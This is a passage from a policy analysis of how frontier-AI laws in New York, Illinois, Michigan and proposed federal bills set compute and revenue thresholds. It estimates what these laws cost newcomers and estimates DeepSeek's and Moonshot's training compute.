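Governor Kathy Hochul proposed scaling back the RAISE Act after lobbying from the tech industry, according to Ha (2025) in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. She approved the original bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments (Davis Polk, *New York Joins California Regulating Development Frontier AI Models*). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

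The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) repealed the whole 2025 article and replaced it with a new one. The new text has no minimum training cost, no distillation clause and no ban on deploying a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A developer's tier now depends on a $500 million revenue test, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls identical to SB 53's. Maximum penalties fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

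The table applies both texts to four invented companies.

| Company | 2025 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $5 million; distilled a covered model for $8 million | No duties | No duties |
| Revenue of $40 million; trained above 10^26 for $150 million | Full duties | Light duties |
| Revenue of $2 billion; trained above 10^26 for $150 million, then distilled that model for $8 million | Full duties for both models | Full duties for the larger model only |
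| Revenue of $2 billion; trained above 10^26 for $95 million | No duties | Full duties |

The revenue test exempted companies like the one with $40 million in revenue, which can raise enough money for a very large training run but have not yet sold much. These are the newcomers that investors worried about in the debate over SB 1047. The test changed nothing for the small startup that used distillation, because it already had no duties.

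A few developers are worse off. Without the $100 million floor, smaller companies will cross the 10^26 threshold as chips get cheaper, although most would start with the light duties. The university exemption now covers only institutions in New York and a public research consortium there. An out-of-state private university with revenue above $500 million would be a large frontier developer if it trained a covered model used in New York, though few universities have $143 million for a training run.

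The amendments also narrowed the definition of an incident to the four categories in SB 53. The 2025 text would have required a developer to report a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of increased risk. The Hugging Face break-in fits that earlier definition better than the new one.

### Registration and the duties from January 2027

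From 1 January 2027, every frontier developer in New York must publish a report on each new frontier model, containing the same seven basic items that California requires. Developers must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of establishing that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has, compared with 15 days in California. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, New York's limit is 24 hours. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that companies that only host, license or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers.

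As in California, only large frontier developers need a safety framework and regular summaries of internal risks, and only they face fines under the act.

The registration requirement is new. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The office opened its portal on 10 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), and companies have until 1 January to register. The statement gives the company's names, addresses and contacts. A privately held company must also list everyone who owns, or recently owned, 5 percent or more of it. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

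The paperwork costs little, and the penalty for not filing it is also low, at $1,000 a day plus any unpaid fees. The fee could matter more. Large frontier developers must pay "pro rata shares" of the office's operating costs, but the act does not specify what the shares are proportional to. Suppose the office costs $5 million a year and ten companies register. If they pay equally, the fee is a fixed cost of $500,000 each, or 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue. If they pay in proportion to revenue, and their combined revenue is $1 trillion, that company owes $2,500. The office can decide by regulation how to divide the costs.

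The office must publish a list of the companies that register, which will give outsiders an official record of who is in the upper tier. Neither California nor the EU has provided one so far. The list will not include developers above 10^26 operations with revenue of $500 million or less, so newcomers will be as hard to count as before.

### Illinois and the yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those of the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must report critical incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk. The reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general, according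 to Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit. Large frontier developers must hire an outside party to check their compliance every year, starting in 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act also has rules on auditors' access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's bill summary, *IL SB0315*. In *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), the law firm Cooley contrasts the audit requirement with earlier laws that rely on documents developers write about themselves.

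An audit's price will depend on how much the auditor has to examine. As a rough illustration, six auditors working for ten weeks at $400 an hour would cost $960,000, not counting the time the company's staff spend answering questions. That is about 0.2 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million and 0.002 percent for one with $50 billion.

A safety framework is also mostly a fixed cost, but a company can control much of it. A newcomer can write a short framework, borrow the structure of incumbents' published ones, and spend less on updates in later years. It cannot reduce the cost of an annual audit in the same way, because even a small company's auditor needs people who understand both compliance and the safety of large models, and those people have to learn how the company works before they can judge it. Auditors with these skills may also be scarce at first, and an incumbent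 with many models to check is a more attractive client than a company with one.

Part of the audit's cost depends on how many models a company has and how long its frameworks are, so a newcomer that promises little in its framework might pay less. Even at five times the illustrative figure, an audit would cost the smallest company required to buy one about 1 percent of its revenue. The same audit would cost a startup with $20 million in revenue nearly a quarter of its sales, which is why the revenue test matters much more in Illinois than in a state that requires only documents.

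### The year a company passes $500 million

A hypothetical company trains a model above 10^26 operations in 2027 and has revenue of $300 million that year and $600 million in 2028. Throughout 2028 it has only the light duties. On 1 January 2029 it becomes a large frontier developer in California and New York, and in Illinois too if the revenue test there works the same way. It must then publish a framework, register in New York, produce regular summaries of internal risks and arrange its first Illinois audit.

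If the heavier duties cost $5 million a year and the audit another $1 million, the total is 1 percent of the company's 2028 revenue. Much of the work falls in the first year, but the company would have two months to prepare, because at that rate of growth its revenue would pass $500 million around the end of October.

A company that ends the year very close to the threshold has more reason to avoid it than one that is growing this fast. With $497 million in sales by mid-December, it could delay signing a few contracts until January and put off $6 million in costs for a year. Delaying contracts is much easier than turning customers away for good, so if companies bunch below the revenue threshold at all, they would most likely do it in late December. The delay would not help a fast-growing company for long.

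An acquisition can trigger the duties immediately, because affiliates' revenue counts. On a literal reading, a startup with $20 million in revenue that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations becomes a large frontier developer on the day a company with $2 billion in revenue buys it. The buyer can afford to comply, so this is more a planning problem than a barrier.

### Michigan's spending test

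The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) bases its thresholds on the cost of computing power rather than on operations or revenue. As introduced, it applies to a developer that has made a foundation model with at least $5 million of computing power and, within the past 12 months, one or more models with at least $100 million of computing power in total. These developers would have to publish a safety protocol, issue a public report at least every 90 days and pay for a yearly audit.

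Michigan's test adds up a company's spending across models, which makes it harder to escape through efficiency. A laboratory that trains several leading models in a year, each just below 10^26 operations, has no duties under the three enacted laws if it has never crossed that threshold, but it would easily spend $100 million and meet Michigan's test. A company that trained twelve models for $10 million each would also meet it, even though each run would be close to the EU's threshold of 10^25 and far below the American threshold of 10^26.

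The bill is much harsher on newcomers that have money but no sales. It has no lower tier, so a startup has no duties until its compute spending reaches $100 million, when all of them apply. At the same hypothetical cost of $6 million, compliance would add 6 percent to that startup's compute spending, compared with 1.2 percent of revenue for the smallest company in the upper tier in California or New York. Because the bill counts spending over a 12-month window, a company that spent $150 million on a model and then trained nothing for over a year would stop being a large developer even while it was still selling that model.

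The bill was still in a House committee in March 2026, according to LegiList's bill-tracking page *HB 4668*, and CSIS says it is not close to final approval.

### Do differing state laws weigh more on small companies?

Critics of state AI laws often argue that every new state adds to a patchwork of rules that small companies are least able to follow. The Michigan Chamber, the state's main business lobby, warned in *House panel considers sweeping bill to regulate AI* (2025) that such bills risk "a patchwork of conflicting and duplicative rules". The Reason Foundation wrote that states were pointing "in different directions", citing New York's 2025 text and the Michigan bill as examples.

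That was a fair description of the bills in late 2025, which could differ even within one state. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would have defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* for more than $100 million, while New York's 2025 text required both. But New York has since dropped its version, Michigan has not passed its bill, and the Illinois law follows California's definitions. A company that works out its position under SB 53 has therefore done nearly all the work for New York and Illinois.

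The duties still differ, but a company can handle most differences by following the strictest rule. An incident report ready within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day limit, and one basic report on a new model can serve both California and New York. The company still has to send reports to different agencies and have a lawyer check each law. If that takes 50 hours at $500 an hour for each extra state, New York and Illinois together add $50,000, or less than 0.04 percent of the cost of one training run at 10^26.

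An incumbent pays about the same for lawyers, so the critics are right that the smaller company pays more relative to its size, but the amount is too small to keep anyone out of the market. New York's fee and Illinois's audit cost more, but only companies with revenue above $500 million pay for them. These requirements add duties but don't conflict with each other. A single national law with the same audit would cost each company about as much, so the audit's cost bears on how strict the rules should be, not on how many states write them.

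Differing definitions would be a more serious problem for newcomers. For example, if Michigan's bill became law, a startup with $50 million in revenue that spent $120 million training a model above 10^26 operations would have light duties in three states and the full set in Michigan. Compliance would cost perhaps $6 million, or 12 percent of its revenue. An incumbent is above every threshold, so it doesn't need to study where each one lies. It also already has a framework and an Illinois auditor whose work it could probably reuse.

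The three enacted laws may also diverge. California is considering state licensing of auditors and a 48-hour deadline for incident reports, while New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation. New York lets a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard approved by the office, but has no similar provision for reports already sent to California or Illinois.

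## Newcomers that trained below the lines: DeepSeek and Moonshot

Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, have built models that come close to the best American ones, using far less training compute than any American threshold. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, and Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, each used about a third of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP and a thirtieth of the 10^26 FLOP threshold in the three state laws. Few developers publish enough detail for outsiders to calculate this, but both companies did. Their 2026 models are larger, and Moonshot's have probably crossed the EU threshold.

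### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024), the company pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The standard formula for training compute gives 6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Later stages took under 5 percent of the chip-hours, so including them raises the total only to about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP.

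The report also gives the cost figure that made DeepSeek famous, $5.576 million. It comes from multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour for the Nvidia H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. DeepSeek states that this excludes earlier research and trial runs. It also excludes salaries and the training of DeepSeek-R1, the model whose reasoning V3 was trained to imitate. If DeepSeek had bought its 2,048 H800s at, say, $30,000 each, it would have needed about $61 million before training anything.

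The excluded computing can easily exceed the final run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares what OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent on research computing with the estimated cost of the runs behind their released models. If DeepSeek followed the same pattern, its research computing for V3 cost more than $11 million.

DeepSeek's figures can also be used to check the cost of reaching the EU threshold. Training V3 took 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, and reaching 10^25 FLOP would have taken 45 trillion tokens, or 8.1 million chip-hours. Clark's method gives 5.2 million, even with the allowance for mishaps. At $2.74 per chip-hour, the run would have cost $22 million rather than $14 million. It would have lasted five and a half months on DeepSeek's own cluster.

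### Kimi K2

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), describes a model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That comes to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than V3.

This leaves out reinforcement learning and the synthetic text that Moonshot mixed into its training data, both of which count under the EU guidelines. Including them is unlikely to bring the total to 10^25. If Moonshot had generated the synthetic text with a model as large as K2, it would have needed about 110 trillion tokens, seven times K2's training set, to reach that level.

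### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Its model card on Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active, more than three times K2's active count. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, notes that Moonshot did not disclose how much text, how many chips or how many chip-hours it used. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, also from 2026, has 49 billion active parameters, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a Substack post.

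The table shows how much text it would take to bring each model to the EU threshold in pre-training alone.

| Model | Active parameters | Compute on 15 trillion tokens | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 45 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 2.9 × 10^24 | 52 trillion |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 billion | 4.4 × 10^24 | 34 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 9.4 × 10^24 | 16 trillion |

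DeepSeek's V4 Pro could be on either side of the EU threshold. Moonshot's K3 is more likely to be above it, because K3 needed only slightly more training text than K2 to reach that level, and the compute Moonshot used after pre-training also counts. To reach the American threshold, K3 would have needed 160 trillion tokens, ten times as many as K2.

The likely supply of chips supports the same conclusion. 华尔街见闻 guesses that Moonshot, like DeepSeek, has several thousand chips of the H100's generation but no large installation of Nvidia's newer systems. If Moonshot used 5,000 chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did, it would pass 10^25 in about ten weeks and 10^26 in 22 months. K3 came out only a year after K2, which would be too little time to reach 10^26 at that rate.

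Kimi K3.1 Pro followed in late October, and Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) describes it as a further-trained version of K3, so its training compute includes K3's. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot reported using substantially more reinforcement learning but published a launch post instead of a technical report. The same 5,000 chips could have added at most about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP in the 14 weeks between the two launches. A reasonable estimate for K3.1 Pro is therefore between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put it in the EU's stricter class and outside all three state laws. The estimate could be too low if Moonshot had many more chips than 华尔街见闻 assumes.

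### How far behind the best closed models

When it was released, V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading American model that was then seven months old. SemiAnalysis gives V3 an average score of 94.1 across four benchmarks and GPT-4o 95.5.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more careful calculation for late 2026. It measures each open model's lag as the time between the first day a closed model on public sale had an equal or higher score and the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a benchmark index designed for comparisons over time. K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot released the weights. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared in the 29 days since the release. The leading closed model,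 Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Earlier lags at release were 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

Other measures show a wider gap. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its capabilities index. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. If that pattern still holds, three months is at the low end. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

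For a newcomer trying to sell a product, the comparison with models on sale matters most. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58 and cost twice as much to use. Moonshot is therefore no longer a newcomer, and it probably reached this score with less than half the compute that would bring it under California's law.

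### Better algorithms

V3 saves compute without being a smaller model, because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. A model with the same 671 billion parameters, all active for every token, would have needed 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on the same text, 18 times as much. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which does use all its parameters, took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the EU line and nearly twelve times V3's compute. V3, released five months later and well below the line, outperformed Llama 3.1 405B and the other open models in DeepSeek's tests.

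DeepSeek also trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic. That made training cheaper but did not lower the compute total under the EU guidelines, which count an 8-bit operation the same as any other.

Moonshot saved compute by using a different algorithm, Muon, to adjust its models' parameters. *Kimi K2* cites experiments in which Muon substantially outperformed the usual algorithm, AdamW, with the same model size, data and compute. For K3, Moonshot changed the attention layers, which relate distant parts of a text. Three-quarters of them keep a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with every earlier one, so their computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. Moonshot's Kimi website puts the combined gain in training efficiency over K2 at about 2.5 times.

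Any newcomer can copy much of this. K3 uses DeepSeek's methods for compressing attention and spreading work among experts, and Moonshot has published code of its own. This partly answers the worry that newcomers will need more compute than incumbents to build an equally good model. But Anthropic, whose 2026 models mostly stayed below 10^26, does not publish its best methods, so newcomers cannot copy them.

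### Distillation

A developer can also save compute by distilling an existing model into a new one. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours for all of V3's post-training, including distilling reasoning from R1. Moonshot trained nine specialist versions of K3 and then distilled them into one model. The EU guidelines exclude the compute used to train a stronger teacher model, but it isn't clear whether the exclusion covers teachers a company makes from its own base model.

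US agencies and American developers accuse Chinese laboratories of distilling American models on a large scale. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, relays Moonshot's reply that K3's gains came from its own architecture. It also argues that K3.1 Pro refutes the idea that Chinese progress depends entirely on distillation, since Moonshot improved the model after Anthropic and others had tightened their defenses. The improvement is only weak evidence, because Moonshot could have kept outputs collected earlier, and most of K3.1 Pro's training was carried over from K3. The architectural gains are real, but they don't show how much the outputs of American models added.

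American newcomers now also distill open Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that the startup Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to write early post-training data for its own model, and that the coding company Cursor used Kimi to help build Composer 2.

### Computation spent on the answer

A model can improve its results without further training by reasoning at length before it answers, or by producing several answers and keeping the best one. This extra computation does not count toward a training threshold. K3 takes about 2 × 10^11 operations to produce one token, so writing 50,000 tokens of reasoning for a difficult question takes about 10^16. A billion such answers would take about 10^25 operations, which is the EU's threshold for training.

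This changes when a newcomer has to pay, because it must fund training before it has customers, whereas customers can pay for answers as they use them. The newcomer still needs chips. Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch because it lacked the computing power to serve them.

### Is compute a poor proxy for risk?

In 2024 the computer scientist Sara Hooker, then head of the AI developer Cohere's research lab, made the best-known case against compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast. Hooker also argues that techniques applied after training can greatly change what a model can do, and training thresholds don't account for them.

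Defenders accept much of this. Heim and Koessler call compute thresholds one tool among many, and think it is misguided to ask whether capability thresholds would be better, since a regulator can use both. They argue that compute only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. They also recommend studying "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for improvements in algorithms. If Moonshot trained K3 on 15.5 trillion tokens, its pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU line. Adjusted for the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency, that equals 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP of K2-style training.

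Evidence since 2024 has mostly supported Hooker's view of the threshold numbers themselves. DeepSeek's V3 outperformed a model trained with nearly twelve times as much compute. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is a more direct test because it concerns danger as well as general ability. According to Maier, Moonshot measured how well the model could write working exploits for software flaws and reduced that ability before publishing the weights. The company evidently thought the model could be dangerous even though it was probably trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and no American state law required the company to check.

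This is a serious problem for the reply that compute is only a first filter. If the filter catches too many models, some effort is wasted but later tests can release the harmless ones, whereas a dangerous model that it misses may face no later test. In the EU, the Commission can correct such a miss by designating a model below the threshold, but California, New York and Illinois have no equivalent.

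Compute still matters, however. Moonshot argued in K3's technical report that open-weight developers had put too much effort into improvements after pre-training and would fall further behind unless they also trained larger models. It then tripled the number of active parameters. Within one company's range of models, more compute still tends to mean more ability. But the amount of ability that a given amount of compute produces has changed, so a fixed threshold can remain useful for ranking models and still be set at the wrong level.

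A threshold based on effective compute would track ability better, but it would remove the exemption from newcomers that had stayed below a raw-compute threshold by being efficient.

### What this means for entry

DeepSeek and Moonshot support the exemption hypothesis well at the American threshold of 10^26. Neither V3 nor K2 was close to it, and K3.1 Pro probably wasn't either.

V3 and K2 support the argument less well in the EU, because both came out before 2 August 2025, when the duties for GPAI providers began. At release, their developers would have had no duties under the act for models of any size. The two models show that a newcomer could build a competitive model with a third of the threshold's compute, but not that the exemption helped. It would still have been worth having, because the hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year is nearly as much as V3's entire reported training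 cost.

K3 and K3.1 Pro are the first of these models that could have been subject to the stricter duties on release. If K3 crossed 10^25 FLOP, Moonshot had to notify the Commission and lost the exemptions for open models. No public evidence shows whether it notified the Commission. If Moonshot complied, the duties did not stop it from releasing two models near the frontier within about three months. If it did not, K3's success is little evidence of how burdensome compliance is.

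Moonshot's silence about its training data could also make things harder for companies that build on K3. Under the EU guidelines, a company that trains an existing model further becomes a provider once that additional training passes a threshold. If the company cannot estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a hundred times higher for an original with systemic risk than for one without. A startup may not know which threshold applies to K3.

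Both companies also had substantial resources. The Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer funded DeepSeek. Moonshot has roughly 300 staff, according to The Decoder, which is few for a frontier developer, but it also had access to thousands of scarce chips. Efficiency lowered the cost of entry to a level that a well-funded startup could afford. Newcomers that tried the same approach and failed are much harder to find than those that succeeded.

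### Did a legal line set their scale?

No published evidence shows that either company limited its training compute to avoid a rule, but there is direct evidence that US export controls limited it by keeping the best chips from Chinese developers. Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said at the World Economic Forum in 2026, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," Fortune reported. Zhang said this forced the company to concentrate on research and efficiency. Other Chinese developers also had limited compute. Epoch AI estimates that in a single year Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

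The amount of compute used to train the early models fits that account. V3 and K2 used about a third of the EU threshold, whereas a company trying to avoid the stricter class would probably have trained up to just below it.

K3 is the only suspicious case. If it was trained on as much text as K2, its pre-training used 97 percent of the compute allowed under the EU threshold, and Moonshot did not publish K3's token count, although it had published K2's. Moonshot may have wanted to hide how close K3 was to the threshold, but it may also have wanted to keep its methods from competitors or avoid revealing how many chips it could get. If it had been trying to stay within a 3 percent margin, it probably would not have given K3 substantially more reinforcement learning, all of which counts toward the threshold.

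Moonshot's training plans would show whether it cut K3's training text to stay below 10^25 floating-point operations. According to the AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers allocate computing power before training starts, so an early plan should list more text if Moonshot later cut it.

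## The 2026 federal dispute over lowering the line to 10^25

In June 2026, Anthropic proposed that Congress regulate developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in the three state laws. Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably above that threshold. Some of the Claude models that fall outside SB 53 presumably are too, since Sam McCandlish has disclosed that most of the 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 operations. Anthropic combined the lower threshold with a test of company size, and the dispute since then has been largely about whether that test would protect startups.

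### Anthropic's June framework

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover developers that build models taking more than 10^25 FLOP to train and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists the companies this would cover as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and perhaps Meta.

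A covered developer would have to test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would have to publish a safety framework, a risk report at least every six months, and a document on each model that is materially more capable than its earlier models. Within six months of enactment, it would also have to hire an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted reports and publish a review.

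Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block or deter dangerous releases, but offers several ways to do it. An agency could fine a developer, bar it from releasing more models until it corrects a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, the law could let the agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, or require the agency to go to court first.

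The size test differs from SB 53's in two ways that matter to newcomers. Its spending condition would cover a startup with billions of dollars from investors and no sales, which SB 53 leaves in its lower tier. Anthropic also proposes no lower tier, so a company below both money thresholds would have no duties, however much compute it used.

One of the proposals could still affect exempt newcomers. Anthropic wants channels through which covered developers can report unauthorized distillation of their models to the agency and to each other. Several suppliers could then be watching at once for a startup that violates an incumbent's terms by training on its outputs. For some newcomers, that would be a larger obstacle than any reporting requirement.

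### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released their own discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. It has two revenue tiers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* (2026). A company that has trained or started training a frontier model is a frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $50 million in the previous year, and a large frontier developer if that revenue was above $500 million.

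Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) write in *US Federal* that the draft's rules for these developers borrow heavily from the California and New York laws. The draft's compute threshold is therefore probably the same as theirs, 10^26.

Companies in both tiers would have to publish reports on their models and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. Only companies in the upper tier would need a safety framework and audits. The audits would happen at least twice a year, and the auditors would need a license from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body. At the illustrative $1 million per audit used for Illinois, two audits would cost the smallest company in the upper tier 0.4 percent of its revenue.

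The $50 million floor would help the youngest companies. A startup with $40 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 has light duties in California now and will have them in New York from January. The draft would impose no duties on it and would preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. ArentFox Schiff reports that both the preemption and the new federal duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so the startup could then be subject to state law again.

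Incident reporting would be the main added burden for a company between $50 million and $500 million. The draft counts a failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures as an incident, even if it injures no one and causes less than a billion dollars in damage. A broad reading might include every prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, which can happen often. A small company would need staff to separate the serious cases from the trivial ones.

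Obernolte and Trahan introduced a bill based on the draft in July, as the FRONTIER Act.

### Sacks's objection

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The next day, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's former AI czar, wrote in a post that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces part of the post.

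Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports two arguments from Sacks. First, the proposed threshold is about a hundred times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP he associates with leading models, so it would cover developers of much less capable systems. Second, rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small firms, which would give the laboratories an advantage.

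The comparison with 10^27 is misleading. Some of the largest models may well have used that much compute, but most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below even a 10^26 threshold. A 10^25 threshold would cover most of them, unless they used less than a tenth of the compute at which the state laws apply.

His other argument is the entrenchment hypothesis, which investors had already used against SB 1047 in 2024. The hypothesis holds for a 10^25 threshold with no size test. Such a rule would resemble the EU's, and a company can reach that threshold by spending $14 million on computing.

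The objection is much weaker against the June framework, which would impose costs only on companies that have the money to absorb them. If the duties cost $6 million a year, a company at the bottom of the range, with $500 million in AI revenue, would spend 1.2 percent of that revenue on them.

The word "eventually" may refer to growth. More software companies now earn money from AI features, and "AI-derived" revenue could be a broad category. A company with $2 billion in sales, $600 million of it from AI, would be covered once it trained a model above 10^25. Over time, that could bring in many established technology companies but hardly any startups.

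The objection would be even stronger if the law counted a base model's training compute against companies that fine-tune it. The June framework leaves unclear whether a company "develops" a model above 10^25 when it lightly fine-tunes someone else's. If fine-tuning counted as developing, and the law had no size test, a startup could be covered after spending a few thousand dollars to adapt a large open model, and Sacks would be right about a large part of Silicon Valley.

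### Did the leaked bill keep the size test?

Indirect evidence suggests that the bill included the June framework's revenue and spending conditions. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, called it "a translation of those ideas into legislative language", as quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). The conditions are central to the framework, so a faithful translation would include them. Anthropic's earlier support for SB 53 also suggests this, since the company praised that act's exemptions for startups and smaller companies.

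However, Cimino said the bill left out some things Anthropic would like in law. A drafter could also have changed the amounts or the definition of revenue. The statements make it likely that a size test remained, but don't establish what it was.

The size test makes a large difference to a small company. Suppose a startup with $60 million in revenue and $90 million in annual research spending has trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, for about $29 million at the October 2026 price. With the size test in the bill, the startup has no duties. If its revenue doubled every year, it would pass $500 million in the fourth year. Without the test, the startup would have the full duties immediately, and the hypothetical $6 million would equal 10 percent of its revenue.

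The table compares this startup with three other invented companies. It assumes that the Obernolte-Trahan threshold is 10^26 and that the last company has never trained a model above it.

| Company | 10^25 with Anthropic's size test | 10^25 alone | Obernolte-Trahan draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 model, $60 million revenue, $90 million research | No duties | Full duties | No duties |
| 2 × 10^26 model, $60 million revenue, $400 million research | No duties | Full duties | Light duties |
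| 2 × 10^26 model, no revenue, $1.2 billion research | Full duties | Full duties | No duties |
| 8 × 10^25 model, $10 billion revenue | Full duties | Full duties | No duties |

If the size test was kept, Anthropic's version is no stricter than the Obernolte-Trahan draft for either company with $60 million in revenue. It is stricter for the startup with more than a billion dollars to spend and for the efficient incumbent.

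Without a size test, the power to block a model would also hurt a small company more than an incumbent. An incumbent can keep selling its other models during a dispute, but the startup with $60 million in revenue may have only one model, in which case it would lose $5 million for every month that model was off the market.

The leaked bill would make such an order hard to get. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to involve more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.

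### Attacks from the other side

Sacks called the bill too broad, but safety advocates called it too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares it unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves, and the court would give no deference to Commerce or the evaluators. The bill would also preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Commerce could never set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

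Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. That would be bad for safety, but it would reduce the fixed cost that worries Sacks. A company that wanted to raise its rivals' costs would gain more from scarce, licensed auditors and frequent inspections, which are closer to what Obernolte and Trahan proposed.

So the two criticisms are unlikely to both be fully right. A weak law can still burden a small company with paperwork, but it is a poor way to keep rivals out. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the preemption language, and Cimino said the company was also open to discussing the blocking power and the risk thresholds. If these changes lead to stronger duties, the size test will matter more.

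### Who would bear the lower threshold?

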